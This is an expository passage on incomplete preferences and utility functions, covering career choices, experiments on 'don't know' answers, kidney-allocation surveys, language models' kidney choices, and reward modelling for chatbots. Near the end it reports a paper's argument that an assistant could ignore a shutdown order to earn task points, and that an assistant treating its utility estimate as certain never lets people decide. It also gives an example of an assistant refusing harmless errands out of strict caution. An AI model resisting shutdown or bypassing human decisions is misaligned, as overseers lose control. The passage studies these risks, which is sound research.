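| A: law | 4 | $80,000 | 16 | 20 |
| A+: law with a raise | 4 | $85,000 | 16.5 | 21 |
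| B: music | 8 | $40,000 | 20 | 16 |

Both functions put the legal career with the raise (A+) above the one without it (A), so she prefers the raise. But u₁ puts music above both legal careers, and u₂ puts it below both, so she can't rank music against law with or without the raise. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument, and no single utility function can produce it.

The two functions also determine which salaries would settle her choice. She prefers law at $120,000 or more, where u₁ no longer favours music, and music at $60,000 or less. At any salary in between, she has no ranking. If she had only one function, she would be indifferent at a single salary, and an extra dollar would make her prefer law.

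A set of functions can rank gambles even when it can't rank their outcomes. The philosopher Caspar Hare devised a puzzle that we can adapt to the graduate. Let B+ be the musical career with an extra $5,000. A coin toss decides which career she gets:

| | Heads | Tails | Average u₁ | Average u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble X | A+ | B+ | 18.5 | 19 |
| Gamble Y | B | A | 18 | 18 |

Both functions rank X above Y, which makes sense because X guarantees her the extra $5,000. But if the coin lands heads, she has no preference between A+ and B, and if it lands tails, she has none between B+ and A. So she prefers X to Y, although she knows that however the coin lands, she won't prefer what X gives her to what Y would have given her. Some philosophers think this shows she has no good reason to prefer X, but according to the theory of Aumann and his successors, she should prefer it.

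The main drawback of using a set of functions is that it predicts less. Amartya Sen distinguishes between choosing an option that is at least as good as every other and choosing one that is not worse than any other. The graduate can only do the second, and both law and music qualify. The theory can therefore predict that she will not turn down a free raise, but not which career she will choose.

### Losing $5,000 in two steps

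If the graduate may choose either of two careers whenever she can't rank them, she can end up worse off than she started:

1. She works as a lawyer on $85,000 and gets an offer from an orchestra. She has no preference between them, so she may accept, and does.
2. The law firm offers to take her back at $80,000. She has no preference between that and the orchestra either, so she may accept, and does.

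She now does the same job as before for $5,000 less. If she then paid a fee to get her old salary back, she could accept the same two offers again. Unlike the stamp collector, who wanted every swap she paid for, the graduate could have refused either offer without going against her preferences, but she could also accept both without going against them.

She can protect herself by remembering what she has given up. While she is free to keep what she has, she should never swap it for something she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Having left the legal job at $85,000, she would stay in the orchestra rather than go back for $80,000. If the orchestra went bankrupt, she could no longer keep her place there, so the rule would not apply and she could take the lower salary without having been foolish.

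Broome defends a similar rule. He thinks a person who chooses music over a legal career also chooses it over every worse legal career, so she has already decided about the second offer. She may still change her mind, provided she disowns her earlier choice. Her position is puzzling only if she endorses both choices at once. Others add that constant switching misses the point of a career, which needs commitment to succeed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang goes further and holds that when the reasons we are given don't settle a choice, we can create new ones by committing ourselves to an option. This is close to Sartre's view of his student, except that Chang gives the will this role only in such cases.

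Under a rule like this, the graduate's choice depends on her past as well as her options. She may choose either the orchestra or a legal job at $80,000 if she has just finished university, but she must choose the orchestra if she has just left the better legal job. A utility function defined only on careers can't represent this, though one that also includes her history might.

She could also avoid losses by picking u₁ and using it for every decision. Her choices would then look like those of someone who had always cared more about fulfilment, and a single utility function would represent them, even though she might still say that she never found music better. So a record of choices can't always show whether someone's preferences are incomplete, and researchers have had to find ways for people to say that they don't know.

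### "I don't know" as an answer

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked 639 people online to compare pairs of gambles. Each gamble paid one amount if Merriam-Webster's word of the day three days later was a verb, and another amount if it wasn't. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them exactly the same, or say they didn't know how they ranked them.

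Nielsen and Rigotti gave people a reason to answer carefully by telling them that an algorithm would estimate their tastes from their answers and then choose for them between two gambles they had not compared. The algorithm ignored every "don't know", so someone who was unsure could avoid distorting the estimate by saying so.

Thirty-nine percent of participants said "don't know" at least once, but they did so in an average of only 3.3 of their 50 comparisons. Across all participants, about 3 percent of answers were "don't know" and about 4.5 percent were "exactly the same". People seemed to understand the difference between these answers. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked them to compare a gamble with itself, almost everyone ranked both options the same.

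People might not know how to rank two gambles because they are unsure of the odds or of how much risk they want to take. Economists represent the first kind of doubt by a set of probabilities and the second by a set of utility functions. Of the people who felt certain about the chance of a verb, 36 percent still said "don't know" at least once, compared with 43 percent of those who were uncertain. When Nielsen and Rigotti repeated the experiment and told people the exact odds, about as many said "don't know". Most of the doubt therefore seems to have been about people's own tastes, which fits Aumann's theory.

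The participants also made the same comparisons without the options "don't know" and "exactly the same". Their answers then violated transitivity far more often, and the missing options could explain about a third of these violations. Ninety-five percent of participants reversed at least one strict preference between the two rounds. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that many people have gaps in their preferences that they don't notice or report. People reversed themselves most often on the comparisons where others were most likely to say "don't know", which supports this explanation. But one careless click in 50 comparisons would put someone among the 95 percent, so that figure probably exaggerates how many people have such gaps.

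Other experiments also find incomplete preferences, though they disagree about how common these are. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), Cettolin and Riedl found that about half their participants made choices that did not fit theories assuming both that preferences are complete and, roughly, that mixing two gambles with the same sure amount never reverses their ranking. In an earlier version, they ruled out mistakes and fear of regret as explanations, and attributed the pattern to people having no definite odds in mind. It is harder to rule out that some people like leaving a decision to chance. Nielsen and Rigotti warn that such people will look undecided if an experimenter tosses a coin whenever someone says "don't know".

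Letting people postpone a choice avoids this problem. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) found that most people who sometimes put off choosing departed from utility maximization mainly because they hesitated, not because the choices they made were inconsistent. A model with transitive but incomplete preferences fitted most of them better than a single utility function did.

However, some apparent indecision is ordinary indifference. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes an experiment in which 138 people could choose more than one item from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most came close to maximizing a utility function and typically had more than three real ties in their rankings. An experimenter who made them pick one item each time could easily have mistaken those ties for inconsistency.

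For small sums of money, the gaps in people's preferences seem real but few. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that making people choose gives a fairly good picture of their tastes in simple experiments. Gaps may be more common in harder choices, since 76 percent of participants said "don't know" at least once when the gambles were more complicated and ambiguous. These experiments did not include choices between careers, which are more complicated still.

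### Hiring without a common scale

Walasek and Brown (2023) argue in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* that the problem is common in everyday choices. They say people have no general scale of value, such as utility or happiness, on which to compare everything. In their view, people compare things only in a particular respect, which they call a covering value, and different covering values have no common measure.

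Walasek and Brown give the example of a university choosing between two candidates for a job. One has an h-index of 62, a measure of how often other researchers cite her work, and an average teaching score of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. Walasek and Brown hold that nothing determines whether 22 points of h-index are worth more or less than 3 points of teaching, so the university has to decide which measure to go by.

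This seems too strong. If the second candidate's teaching score were only 4.1, hardly any research university would hesitate to hire the first, even though she would still be slightly worse at teaching. People can often make such lopsided comparisons without a common unit. The graduate's two functions also allow for this, since they rank law and music the same way when the difference in salary is very large or very small. So without a common unit, some pairs of candidates may be unranked, but not necessarily all of them.

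Walasek and Brown's other claim is more damaging to utility functions. Without a common scale, they argue, people must rely on how options rank in each respect, and combining several rankings into one leads to inconsistency. They base this on a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about voting. Suppose a committee judges three candidates on research, teaching and administration, and prefers whoever is better in at least two of these:

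| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Ana | Ben | Cal |
| Teaching | Ben | Cal | Ana |
| Administration | Cal | Ana | Ben |

Ana beats Ben on research and administration, Ben beats Cal on research and teaching, and Cal beats Ana on teaching and administration. The committee therefore prefers Ana to Ben, Ben to Cal, and Cal to Ana. A set of utility functions can't represent these preferences any better than one function can, because the ranking given by each function is transitive, and so is any ranking on which they all agree.

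Walasek and Brown admit that it is hard to prove that no common scale exists. They argue that if there is none, many of the inconsistencies psychologists find in people's choices are less puzzling. They leave out the pricing of loving relationships and also gambles, which they doubt are typical of everyday choices, so neither the billionaire's offer nor the experiments with gambles can settle whether they are right. A better test would be to ask people to choose repeatedly between jobs, flats or cameras, let them say "don't know", and see whether in their remaining answers they ever prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

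## Choosing who gets a kidney

Survey participants choose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. They see a few facts about each patient, such as age, number of dependent children and daily drinks before diagnosis. The patient not chosen will stay on dialysis and probably die within a year. This is a tragic trade-off in Tetlock's sense, since it sets one life against another. Researchers have given hundreds of people this choice, partly because computer programs already help match real kidneys with patients and could weigh the patients' features as the public would.

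The usual method is to ask each person about many pairs and fit a utility function to the answers. With made-up weights, it might be:

u = 0.6 × dependents − 0.4 × drinks − 0.05 × age

A childless 30-year-old who has one drink a day scores −1.9, and a 50-year-old with two children and the same habit scores −1.7, so the program would choose the 50-year-old. The formula ranks one patient above the other unless their scores are equal, but people often say they would rather not decide.

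### What a coin toss means

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked two groups about the same 15 pairs of patients. Sixty people had to choose a patient, while 62 others could also answer "flip a coin". In every pair, the same patient (the "majority patient" in the table) got more votes in both groups.

| Group | Majority patient | Minority patient | Coin | Majority share of votes for a patient |
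|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | – | 83% |
| Could toss a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 | 89% |
| Could toss, with each coin vote split in half | 718.5 | 211.5 | – | 77% |

If people tossed a coin only when they found two patients equally deserving, without a coin they would choose between those patients at random. The 275 coin votes would then split evenly, and the majority patients would get 77 percent of the vote. They actually got 83 percent from the people who had to choose, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. To match that figure, the coin votes would have to split about 71 to 29 in favor of the majority patients. Leaving out the coin votes gives 89 percent, which is too high.

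In one especially clear example, 35 of the 62 people who could toss a coin between two patients did so, 22 chose one patient and 5 chose the other. Splitting the coin votes evenly would give the more popular patient 64 percent, but 90 percent of those who had to choose (54 of 60) picked that patient. McElfresh and colleagues also describe two patients who were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other four. Most people would toss a coin between them, but nearly everyone who had to choose picked the lighter drinker. A program that learned only from forced choices would deny the kidney to whoever drank slightly more.

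A utility function can still fit these answers if it treats the coin toss as a third option, for example by assigning 3 to tossing, 2 to choosing the lighter drinker and 1 to choosing the heavier one. But an *expected* utility function that counts only who gets the kidney can't fit them. If the utility is 2 when the lighter drinker gets the kidney and 1 when the heavier drinker does, a fair toss has an expected utility of 1.5, which is less than choosing the lighter drinker. Anyone who prefers the toss therefore violates independence, unless the outcome also includes how the decision was made. Including this is a modest change, since anyone can see whether there was a toss, and people have reasons to care about it. They may think a toss is fairer, or may not want to be responsible for a death, just as the students who took the $9 did not want to be seen refusing to share.

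### Rules for when to toss

McElfresh and colleagues turned several possible reasons for indecision into formulas. Let a be the utility of the patient a person likes better, b the utility of the other, and λ a threshold that varies from person to person. Each possible answer gets a score:

| A person tosses a coin when | Score for choosing the better patient | Score for the coin |
|---|---|---|
| The difference is small | a − b | λ |
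| The difference is large | a − b | 2(a − b) − λ |
| Neither patient is deserving enough | a | λ |
| Both patients are deserving, and not too far apart | a | 2b − λ |
| Neither patient is clearly better on every feature | The better patient's smallest lead on any feature | λ |

The score for choosing the other patient follows the same rule with the patients swapped. A person usually gives the answer with the highest score, but random errors sometimes lead them to give a different one. The probability of an answer with score S is e^S divided by the sum of e^S over all three answers.

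Suppose a person uses the small-difference rule, and a is 3, b is 2 and λ is 1.5. The better patient then scores 1, the other −1 and the coin 1.5, so the person tosses the coin 59 percent of the time, chooses the better patient 36 percent of the time and chooses the other patient 5 percent of the time. Without the coin, the same formula has the person choosing the better patient 88 percent of the time. These figures are very close to what happened with the pair that 35 of 62 people left to the coin. So the first survey rules out reading a coin toss as a sign that two patients are exactly equal, but not as a sign that they are *nearly* equal.

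Near-ties raise the same problem as the cups of coffee. A person may toss a coin between patients who have one and two drinks a day, and between patients who have two and three, but choose the lighter drinker when the patients have one and three. If tossing a coin meant indifference, these preferences would not be transitive. McElfresh and colleagues accept this, and assume that each person has a utility function but answers by combining it with a threshold.

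To compare the rules, they gave two new groups of 132 people 40 random pairs each, and let one group toss a coin. They fitted each model to half of each person's answers and used it to predict the other half. They left out 26 people who could have tossed a coin but never did. The table shows the number of people for whom each model made the best predictions.

| Model | Could toss (106 people) | Had to choose (132 people) |
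|---|---|---|
| Small difference | 29 | 26 |
| Large difference | 11 | 31 |
| Neither deserving | 8 | 1 |
| Both deserving | 22 | 1 |
| No clear lead on every feature | 0 | 2 |
| Standard model without these rules | 5 | 4 |
| Random answers | 1 | 6 |
| Neural network | 30 | 61 |

The people who had to choose could not toss a coin, so the models assume that any who wanted to would either think again or pick at random. In both groups, most people favoured younger patients, lighter drinkers and those with more dependents, whichever model fitted them best.

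The small-difference model did best among the simple models when people could toss a coin, but it was the best of all the models for only about a quarter of them. McElfresh and colleagues conclude that people toss for different reasons. That is plausible, though 20 answers are not many for telling one person's rule from another's. For a typical person, the small-difference model gave the actual answers a probability of about 43 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing at random among three options. The neural network learned the first 20 answers almost perfectly, but for a typical person who could toss, it did slightly worse than guessing on the rest.

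The small-difference model also doesn't distinguish someone who finds two patients too similar to choose between from someone who dislikes being responsible for the choice. It gives the coin a fixed score, λ, so a person who puts a fixed value on avoiding responsibility would toss it in exactly the same cases. The rule that requires a lead on every feature comes closest to incomparability, because it prevents a choice when each patient is better in some way. It was the best fit for hardly anyone, but it is an extreme version of the idea, since even a tiny disadvantage on one feature can prevent a choice.

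### The same dilemma on another day

A utility function fitted to one survey is useful only if the person would give much the same answers again. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed people 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks and asked which patient in each pair should get a kidney. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that people would be less likely to notice the repeats. The larger of the paper's two studies recruited 82 people, and 52 answered enough questions to be included.

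In one of the repeated pairs, patient A would gain 10 years of life, has an elderly dependent, has waited five years, will be able to work 20 hours a week and is underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents, has waited three years, will be able to work 40 hours a week and is obese. Over all the sessions, A got 53 percent of the votes. A typical person chose the same patient 86 percent of the time, and the figures for two other controversial pairs were 86 and 88 percent. On three easy pairs, where almost everyone agreed, the figure was over 99 percent. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer on any of the six pairs.

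These changes don't seem to be slips. People had to confirm each choice, and went back to change it less than 2 percent of the time. They also took longer over their unusual answers. For the pair above, these took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds for their usual ones.

Boerstler and colleagues then estimated how much weight each person gave each feature, and calculated how far apart the two patients were on that person's scale. On the controversial pairs, people changed their answers more when the patients were closer together, with a correlation of 0.54 between distance and stability. Part of this correlation may arise because the weights were estimated from the same answers. Someone who keeps switching between two patients will tend to get weights that place those patients close together.

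Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for millions of possible pairs. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for 80 percent of pairs, and models of two different people did so for 73 percent. As a benchmark, the researchers simulated someone who always follows a fixed order of priorities, starting with time on the waiting list. Models of this simulated person made the same prediction for 89 percent of pairs. The researchers take the gap between 80 and 89 percent as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next.

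The comparison does not fully support that conclusion, because the simulated person never makes a mistake. If a real person had one fixed utility function but sometimes misjudged close calls, their models would also differ between sessions. A fairer benchmark would have the simulated person make such errors about as often as real people changed their answers.

### What people said they were doing

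Interviews can reveal changes in how people decide that can't be seen from their answers alone. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about which features should count, and asked them to talk through three pairs of patients. People in the earlier study had often changed their answers on two of those pairs.

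Half of those interviewed did not give every extra unit of a feature the same weight. One cared whether a patient had any dependents but not whether there were one or two, and said losing a parent is terrible in either case. Others counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, when the risk of dying on dialysis gets serious. Some counted dependents only if they were young. Keswani and colleagues criticize the usual formula, which gives each feature a fixed weight, because it can't represent these rules. But other utility functions can, since a function can give the same number to patients with one and two children, or jump when a patient has waited five years.

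Other rules do more damage because they depend on the comparison and not just on each patient. One person put years of life gained first and looked at dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means a difference of less than five years, and apply the rule to three patients:

| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 2 |
| Y | 14 | 1 |
| Z | 18 | 0 |

X beats Y because the two would gain a similar number of years and X has more dependents. Y beats Z for the same reason. But Z beats X, because Z would gain eight more years. No utility function can represent this cycle. Adding random error to the function doesn't help, because these choices come from following the rule exactly. Another person gave waiting time more weight when the patients were similar in other respects, which could produce the same kind of cycle.

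It is unclear whether anyone really chooses in circles. Keswani and colleagues asked about only three pairs, and a person who noticed the circle might give up the rule. People may also describe their methods badly. Many said that giving each feature a weight came closest to what they did, but they could say only which features mattered more, not how much.

Four of the 20 people interviewed changed their minds about a feature during the interview. One had said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't matter, then started using them as a sign of quality of life. Six expressed doubt about their decisions, and some wanted more information about the patients. One chose a patient and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision". Another liked the idea of letting a computer decide because then they wouldn't need to feel guilty. Such guilt could make someone toss a coin even if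 they had a clear view of who should get the kidney.

### Noise, an unfinished ranking or no ranking

There are at least three explanations for why people change their answers. They may have one utility function and apply it with random errors. They may still be working out what they think. Or they may have no ranking of some patients, and pick one because the survey requires it. Each explanation predicts something different:

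| Explanation | Over many sessions | If one patient improves slightly |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | Changes continue at the same rate, mostly on close calls | That patient gets slightly more votes |
| A ranking still forming | Changes become rarer as people settle their views | It depends on how far they have got |
| No ranking | Changes may continue, unless people stick to their earlier choice | Votes may hardly move |

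Random error explains much of why people changed their answers. They rarely did so on easy pairs, and did so most when two patients were close on their own scale, as we would expect if each person had a fixed utility function but made random errors in applying it. Simple models also predict people's choices fairly well. In a later analysis of the kidney surveys, a small neural network that had seen 20 of a person's forced choices correctly predicted 82 percent of the rest.

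The interviews show that people were still forming some of their views, at least while they were giving reasons. Answering a survey may prompt less reflection than talking to an interviewer, so the forming of views may explain less of what happened over the ten sessions. One could check whether people's answers agree more across their last few sessions than across their first few, as they should if people were settling their views.

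It is harder to find evidence that people have no ranking at all. People seem to rank the two patients who differ by one drink a week, even though they still toss a coin between them. Nothing counts in favour of the heavier drinker, and nearly everyone who has to choose picks the lighter one. They just don't seem to think this ranking should decide who lives. The pair in which A has a dependent and B would gain ten more years would be a better test. If people still wanted to toss a coin after B's gain rose from 20 years to 21, and their forced choices barely changed, that would resemble the graduate who couldn't choose between law and music. Researchers would still have to rule out that people simply like tossing coins, for example by also offering "I don't know" as an answer.

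For most pairs of patients, a single noisy utility function seems to describe one person's choices reasonably well. It works worst on the hard cases. Boerstler and colleagues point out that these are also the most informative, because they show where a person's choice switches from one patient to the other. If the person's answers to hard cases keep changing, a researcher can collect many of them and still not know where that point lies.

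### Language models that seldom toss a coin

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can answer the same questions. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3 and R1, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may behave differently.

The researchers gave each model 14 pairs of patients from the earlier work, 60 times each. People chose the less popular patient in 17 percent of their answers, while the models did so in between 0.2 percent (Llama) and 6.3 percent (Gemini 1.5 Pro). One model can be expected to vary less than a crowd, as would a single person who answered the same questions repeatedly. Dickerson and colleagues reply that they are not treating a model as a population. If hospitals all consulted the same system, its one answer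 would replace the range of answers that people would have given.

The models hardly ever tossed a coin when they had the option. Claude 3.5 Haiku tossed it most often, but still much less than people did. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, led GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 to toss the coin almost every time, but they also began to produce gibberish.

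In another test, the eight kinds of patient differed in age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (healthy or with skin cancer in remission). Dickerson and colleagues ranked them by how often each was chosen over the others, using answers from 289 people and 30 runs of each model. People generally put age first, but they ranked a healthy 70-year-old who seldom drank above a 30-year-old heavy drinker whose skin cancer was in remission. Both DeepSeek models ranked every younger patient above every older one. Llama and Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked every light drinker above every heavy drinker.

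Dickerson and colleagues compare this to lexicographic preferences, but with only eight kinds of patient, a simple utility function can represent the preferences, as one did for the cinema seats. If being young is worth 4 points, drinking little 2 and being healthy 1, the totals give DeepSeek's ranking. Changing the points to 4, 3 and 2 gives the human ranking. On this test, a utility function could represent both the models' and the people's rankings, though they weighed the features differently. Some of the models' priorities were also fragile. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked old, light drinkers with past cancer just ahead of young, healthy heavy drinkers, choosing them in 50 percent of their contests compared with 49 percent, but the order reversed at a higher or lower temperature.

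Finally, Dickerson and colleagues tried to make models answer more like people by fine-tuning them (training them further on a small set of examples). They trained four models, Gemma 3 4B and 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 14B, on 30 answers from each of 132 people, then tested them on each person's other ten answers. Qwen improved most, from 58 to 77 percent accuracy when people had to choose and from 45 to 66 percent when they could toss a coin. A decision tree, a much simpler program that uses a short series of yes-or-no questions about the patients, did about as well, with 78 and 64 percent.

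None of the four models had tossed a coin before this training. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60 percent of their tosses were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they chose a patient in more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had tossed. If people tossed about 30 percent of the time, as in the first survey, about 70 percent of the tosses made by a random program would be wrong, so the models may have learned little more than how often to toss. Some of these errors may be unavoidable, because people might toss in different cases on another day. Nobody in these studies asked the same person twice whether to toss a coin, so it is unclear how much better a model could do.

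## Training a chatbot on people's pairwise choices

The kidney researchers usually fitted a separate model to each person's answers, but companies that train chatbots usually pool many people's choices and fit one set of scores to all of them. A rater reads two replies to the same request and picks the better one, and developers use many such choices to teach the chatbot what people want. Much research on giving AI human values rests on the same idea. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers in the field and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

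### From choices to scores

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic method in three steps:

1. Developers train a language model to follow instructions.
2. They collect people's choices between pairs of replies and use them to train a reward model, a second program that gives each reply a single score.
3. They adjust the language model so that its replies get higher scores.

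The reward model is usually a language model that developers have altered to output one number instead of text. To connect scores with choices, they use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x) and r(y) are the scores of two replies, then

chance of choosing x over y = 1 / (1 + e^(r(y) − r(x)))

The predicted chance that a person picks one reply over another depends only on the difference between the replies' scores, so scores of 1 and 4 give the same prediction as scores of 101 and 104. If the scores are equal, each reply has a 50 percent chance of being picked. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring reply a 73 percent chance, and a three-point lead gives it a 95 percent chance.

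The reward model's penalty for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scored the chosen reply one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scored that reply one point lower. Training adjusts the model little by little to reduce the average penalty.

The result is a utility function with random error added. A reply's score depends on the request and the reply, but not on the reply it competes with. The formula therefore can't represent a rater who likes a blunt reply only when the alternative is evasive, just as a utility function that depends only on the apple can't represent the polite dinner guest. A rater who finds both replies offensive, because both put a price on something she holds sacred, usually has to pick one anyway.

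### Three comparisons that no scores fit

Suppose a user asks how to tell her father that she has left the family's religion. Reply A advises her to be frank, and reply B advises her to wait and be tactful. Improved A gives the same advice as A in clearer words. Raters split 50/50 between A and B and between improved A and B, but 95 percent choose improved A over A. This is the same pattern as in the small-improvement argument, except that it appears across many raters instead of in one graduate's choices.

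1. Raters split evenly between A and B, so r(A) = r(B).
2. They split evenly between improved A and B, so r(improved A) = r(B).
3. It follows that r(improved A) = r(A), so the formula predicts a 50/50 split between those two. But 95 percent of raters chose improved A.

No scores fit all three results, but training still finds the scores that fit best. If each pair gets the same number of votes, the best-fitting scores are those that predict each reply's total wins correctly. With 100 votes on each pair, improved A wins 145 votes, B wins 100 and A wins 55, so their scores are about 0.66, 0 and −0.66.

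| Comparison | Raters | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Improved A over A | 95% | 79% |
| Improved A over B | 50% | 66% |
| B over A | 50% | 66% |

The best fit understates an improvement that nearly everyone noticed, and predicts a preference for improved A over B that the raters didn't have.

The last training step can magnify this error. Developers usually limit how far the chatbot may move from the original model. Under the standard limit, a chatbot that started out equally likely to give any of the three replies ends up giving each with a probability proportional to e^(r/β), where a smaller β means a looser limit. If β is 1, it gives improved A 56 percent of the time and B 29 percent. If β is 0.1, it gives improved A more than 99 percent of the time, so users would hardly ever get tactful advice, even though half the raters preferred it to improved A.

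### Torn raters and divided raters

The votes don't show why the raters split. Each rater may be torn between frankness and tact and choose more or less at random. Or half may firmly prefer frankness and half tact, in which case every rater has a complete ranking and her own utility function. In either case, clearer wording would change few votes against B. So even when no set of scores fits the pooled choices, each rater may still have a utility function.

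If each person is torn between two replies, a chatbot could give either one or set out both, but if people disagree with one another, it should find out which kind of person is asking. Developers could tell these cases apart by showing each rater the same pair of replies on different days, as Boerstler and colleagues did with pairs of kidney patients.

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) study what happens when raters disagree. Three raters who are each consistent can together choose reply x over y, y over z, and z over x, each time by two votes to one, just as the committee's votes on Ana, Ben and Cal formed a cycle. The formula fits these votes best when it gives all three replies the same score, which predicts an even split for every pair.

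Dong and colleagues add that the circle causes trouble only if the reward model can distinguish the replies. A reward model turns each reply into a list of numbers, its representation, and calculates a score from that list. Suppose the list records only whether a reply is polite, and x and z are both polite. They then get the same score, so the model can no longer rank them inconsistently. But it also predicts an even split between x and z, when two-thirds of raters chose z. If the list records enough to distinguish x from z, the circle reappears.

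They prove that the reward model's avoidable error is the sum of two parts. The first comes from treating different replies as the same, and it shrinks as the representation gets richer. The second comes from comparisons that no scores can fit, and it tends to grow as the representation gets richer. In tests on artificial data and on real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot replies, the total error was often smallest at an intermediate level of detail. The same trade-off affects direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the chatbot on people's choices without a separate reward model.

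This is good evidence that one score per reply loses information when developers pool people's choices. It is weaker evidence about a single mind, because the theorem holds even if each rater has an ordinary utility function. It also measures success by how well a model predicts votes. A model that cannot tell two replies apart may predict votes fairly well on average and still give poor advice to someone who cares about the difference.

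### A consistent rater who looks careless

Raters who can't rank the options create a different problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a person with two utility functions. When she must choose between options she can't rank, she combines the two functions with a weight that varies from one occasion to the next.

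In a simplified version of their model, suppose a rater scores reply A at 6 for frankness and 2 for kindness, and reply B at 2 and 6. The improved version of A scores 6.2 and 2.2. For each comparison, the weight she puts on frankness is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the rest of the weight goes to kindness.

- She chooses A over B when the weight is above 0.5, which happens half the time.
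- She chooses improved A over B when the weight is above 0.475, or 52.5 percent of the time.
- She always chooses improved A over A, because it is better in both respects.

One person can therefore produce nearly the same votes as the crowd. A program that assumes a single utility function will treat her changes of mind as errors, even though she makes no mistakes.

Benavoli and colleagues think this could make an AI assistant less likely to defer to people. In their model, an assistant can carry out a new plan, do nothing, or let the person decide. If it has no uncertainty about what she wants and assumes that she makes errors, it treats letting her decide as a needless risk. In 1,000 simulated cases, an assistant that relied on a single best guess at the person's utility never let her decide. They conclude that the usual way of collecting preferences is "flawed from the start" because it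 forces people to choose between replies they can't compare.

Their argument assumes that the assistant treats indecision as error and treats its own estimate as certain. Dropping the second assumption removes much of the danger, even with a single utility function, because an assistant that allows for being wrong can have a reason to ask. The assistant is also idealized, in that it compares expected utilities, and the people in the simulations were artificial. The clearest lesson is that when a rater has to choose one reply but might choose the other tomorrow, her choice gives developers false information about her preferences.

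### Letting raters answer "incomparable"

The obvious remedy is to let judges say that two options are incomparable. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) do this in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, where a judge can also say that the first option is better, that the second is better, or that they are equally good. They argue that comparisons a judge can't decide are informative, because they show where two aims conflict. Developers have often thrown these comparisons away.

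They extend the Bradley–Terry formula so that each option has several scores, one for each aim. Take a self-driving car judged on speed and safety, and let d₁ and d₂ be the first trip's lead on each. With simple settings, the four answers get these strengths:

| Answer | Strength |
|---|---|
| First is better | (d₁ + d₂)/2 |
| Second is better | −(d₁ + d₂)/2 |
| Equally good | 1 |
| Incomparable | \|d₁ − d₂\|/√2 |

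The chance of each answer is proportional to e raised to its strength. If the first trip leads by 3 points on both speed and safety, a judge calls it better 84 percent of the time. If it leads by 3 on speed but trails by 3 on safety, she calls the trips incomparable 94 percent of the time. She most often calls two identical trips "equally good". So the model separates ties from conflicts between speed and safety, which the single score can't do.

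Letting judges call two trips incomparable makes learning harder, because that answer doesn't show which trip was faster and which was safer, so quite different sets of scores can explain it. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more aims, any model that behaves sensibly in these extreme cases has a penalty that isn't convex, so training can settle on scores that aren't the best available. Their method also assumes that developers know how many aims there are, which is reasonable for a car but less so for advice about religion.

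Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also learn a separate score for each value, then combine these scores with weights that differ from person to person. They tried this on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers choosing routes through a road network. Each person's weighted total is still an ordinary utility function, so the method handles disagreement between raters better than conflict between one rater's own values.

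### An order that outranks every task

Benavoli and colleagues also argue that an assistant needs a lexicographic preference for obeying an order to shut down. If obeying earned a finite bonus, however large, and each completed task earned points, an assistant with enough tasks left could earn more by ignoring the order. An infinite bonus would fix that, but every plan that obeys would then be worth infinity, so the assistant couldn't choose between them. They therefore propose two separate scores. The assistant compares plans on obedience first and uses the task score only to break ties. "Non-Archimedean" in their title means that no amount of the lesser good adds up to the greater one.

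This works, but a single utility function can do the same. Obeying is a yes-or-no matter, like keeping a promise, so the promise-keeper's formula can rank it above any number of tasks and still rank the tasks against each other. As with the woman and her forest, the formula has to put a ceiling on the value of everything else.

Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that strict priority is known to cause problems under risk. An assistant that put "do not kill" first might refuse to drive out for coffee, because driving carries a small risk of killing someone. They think an order to shut down largely avoids this problem because it is clear and its effects are easier to foresee.

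### What a $5 gift leaves open

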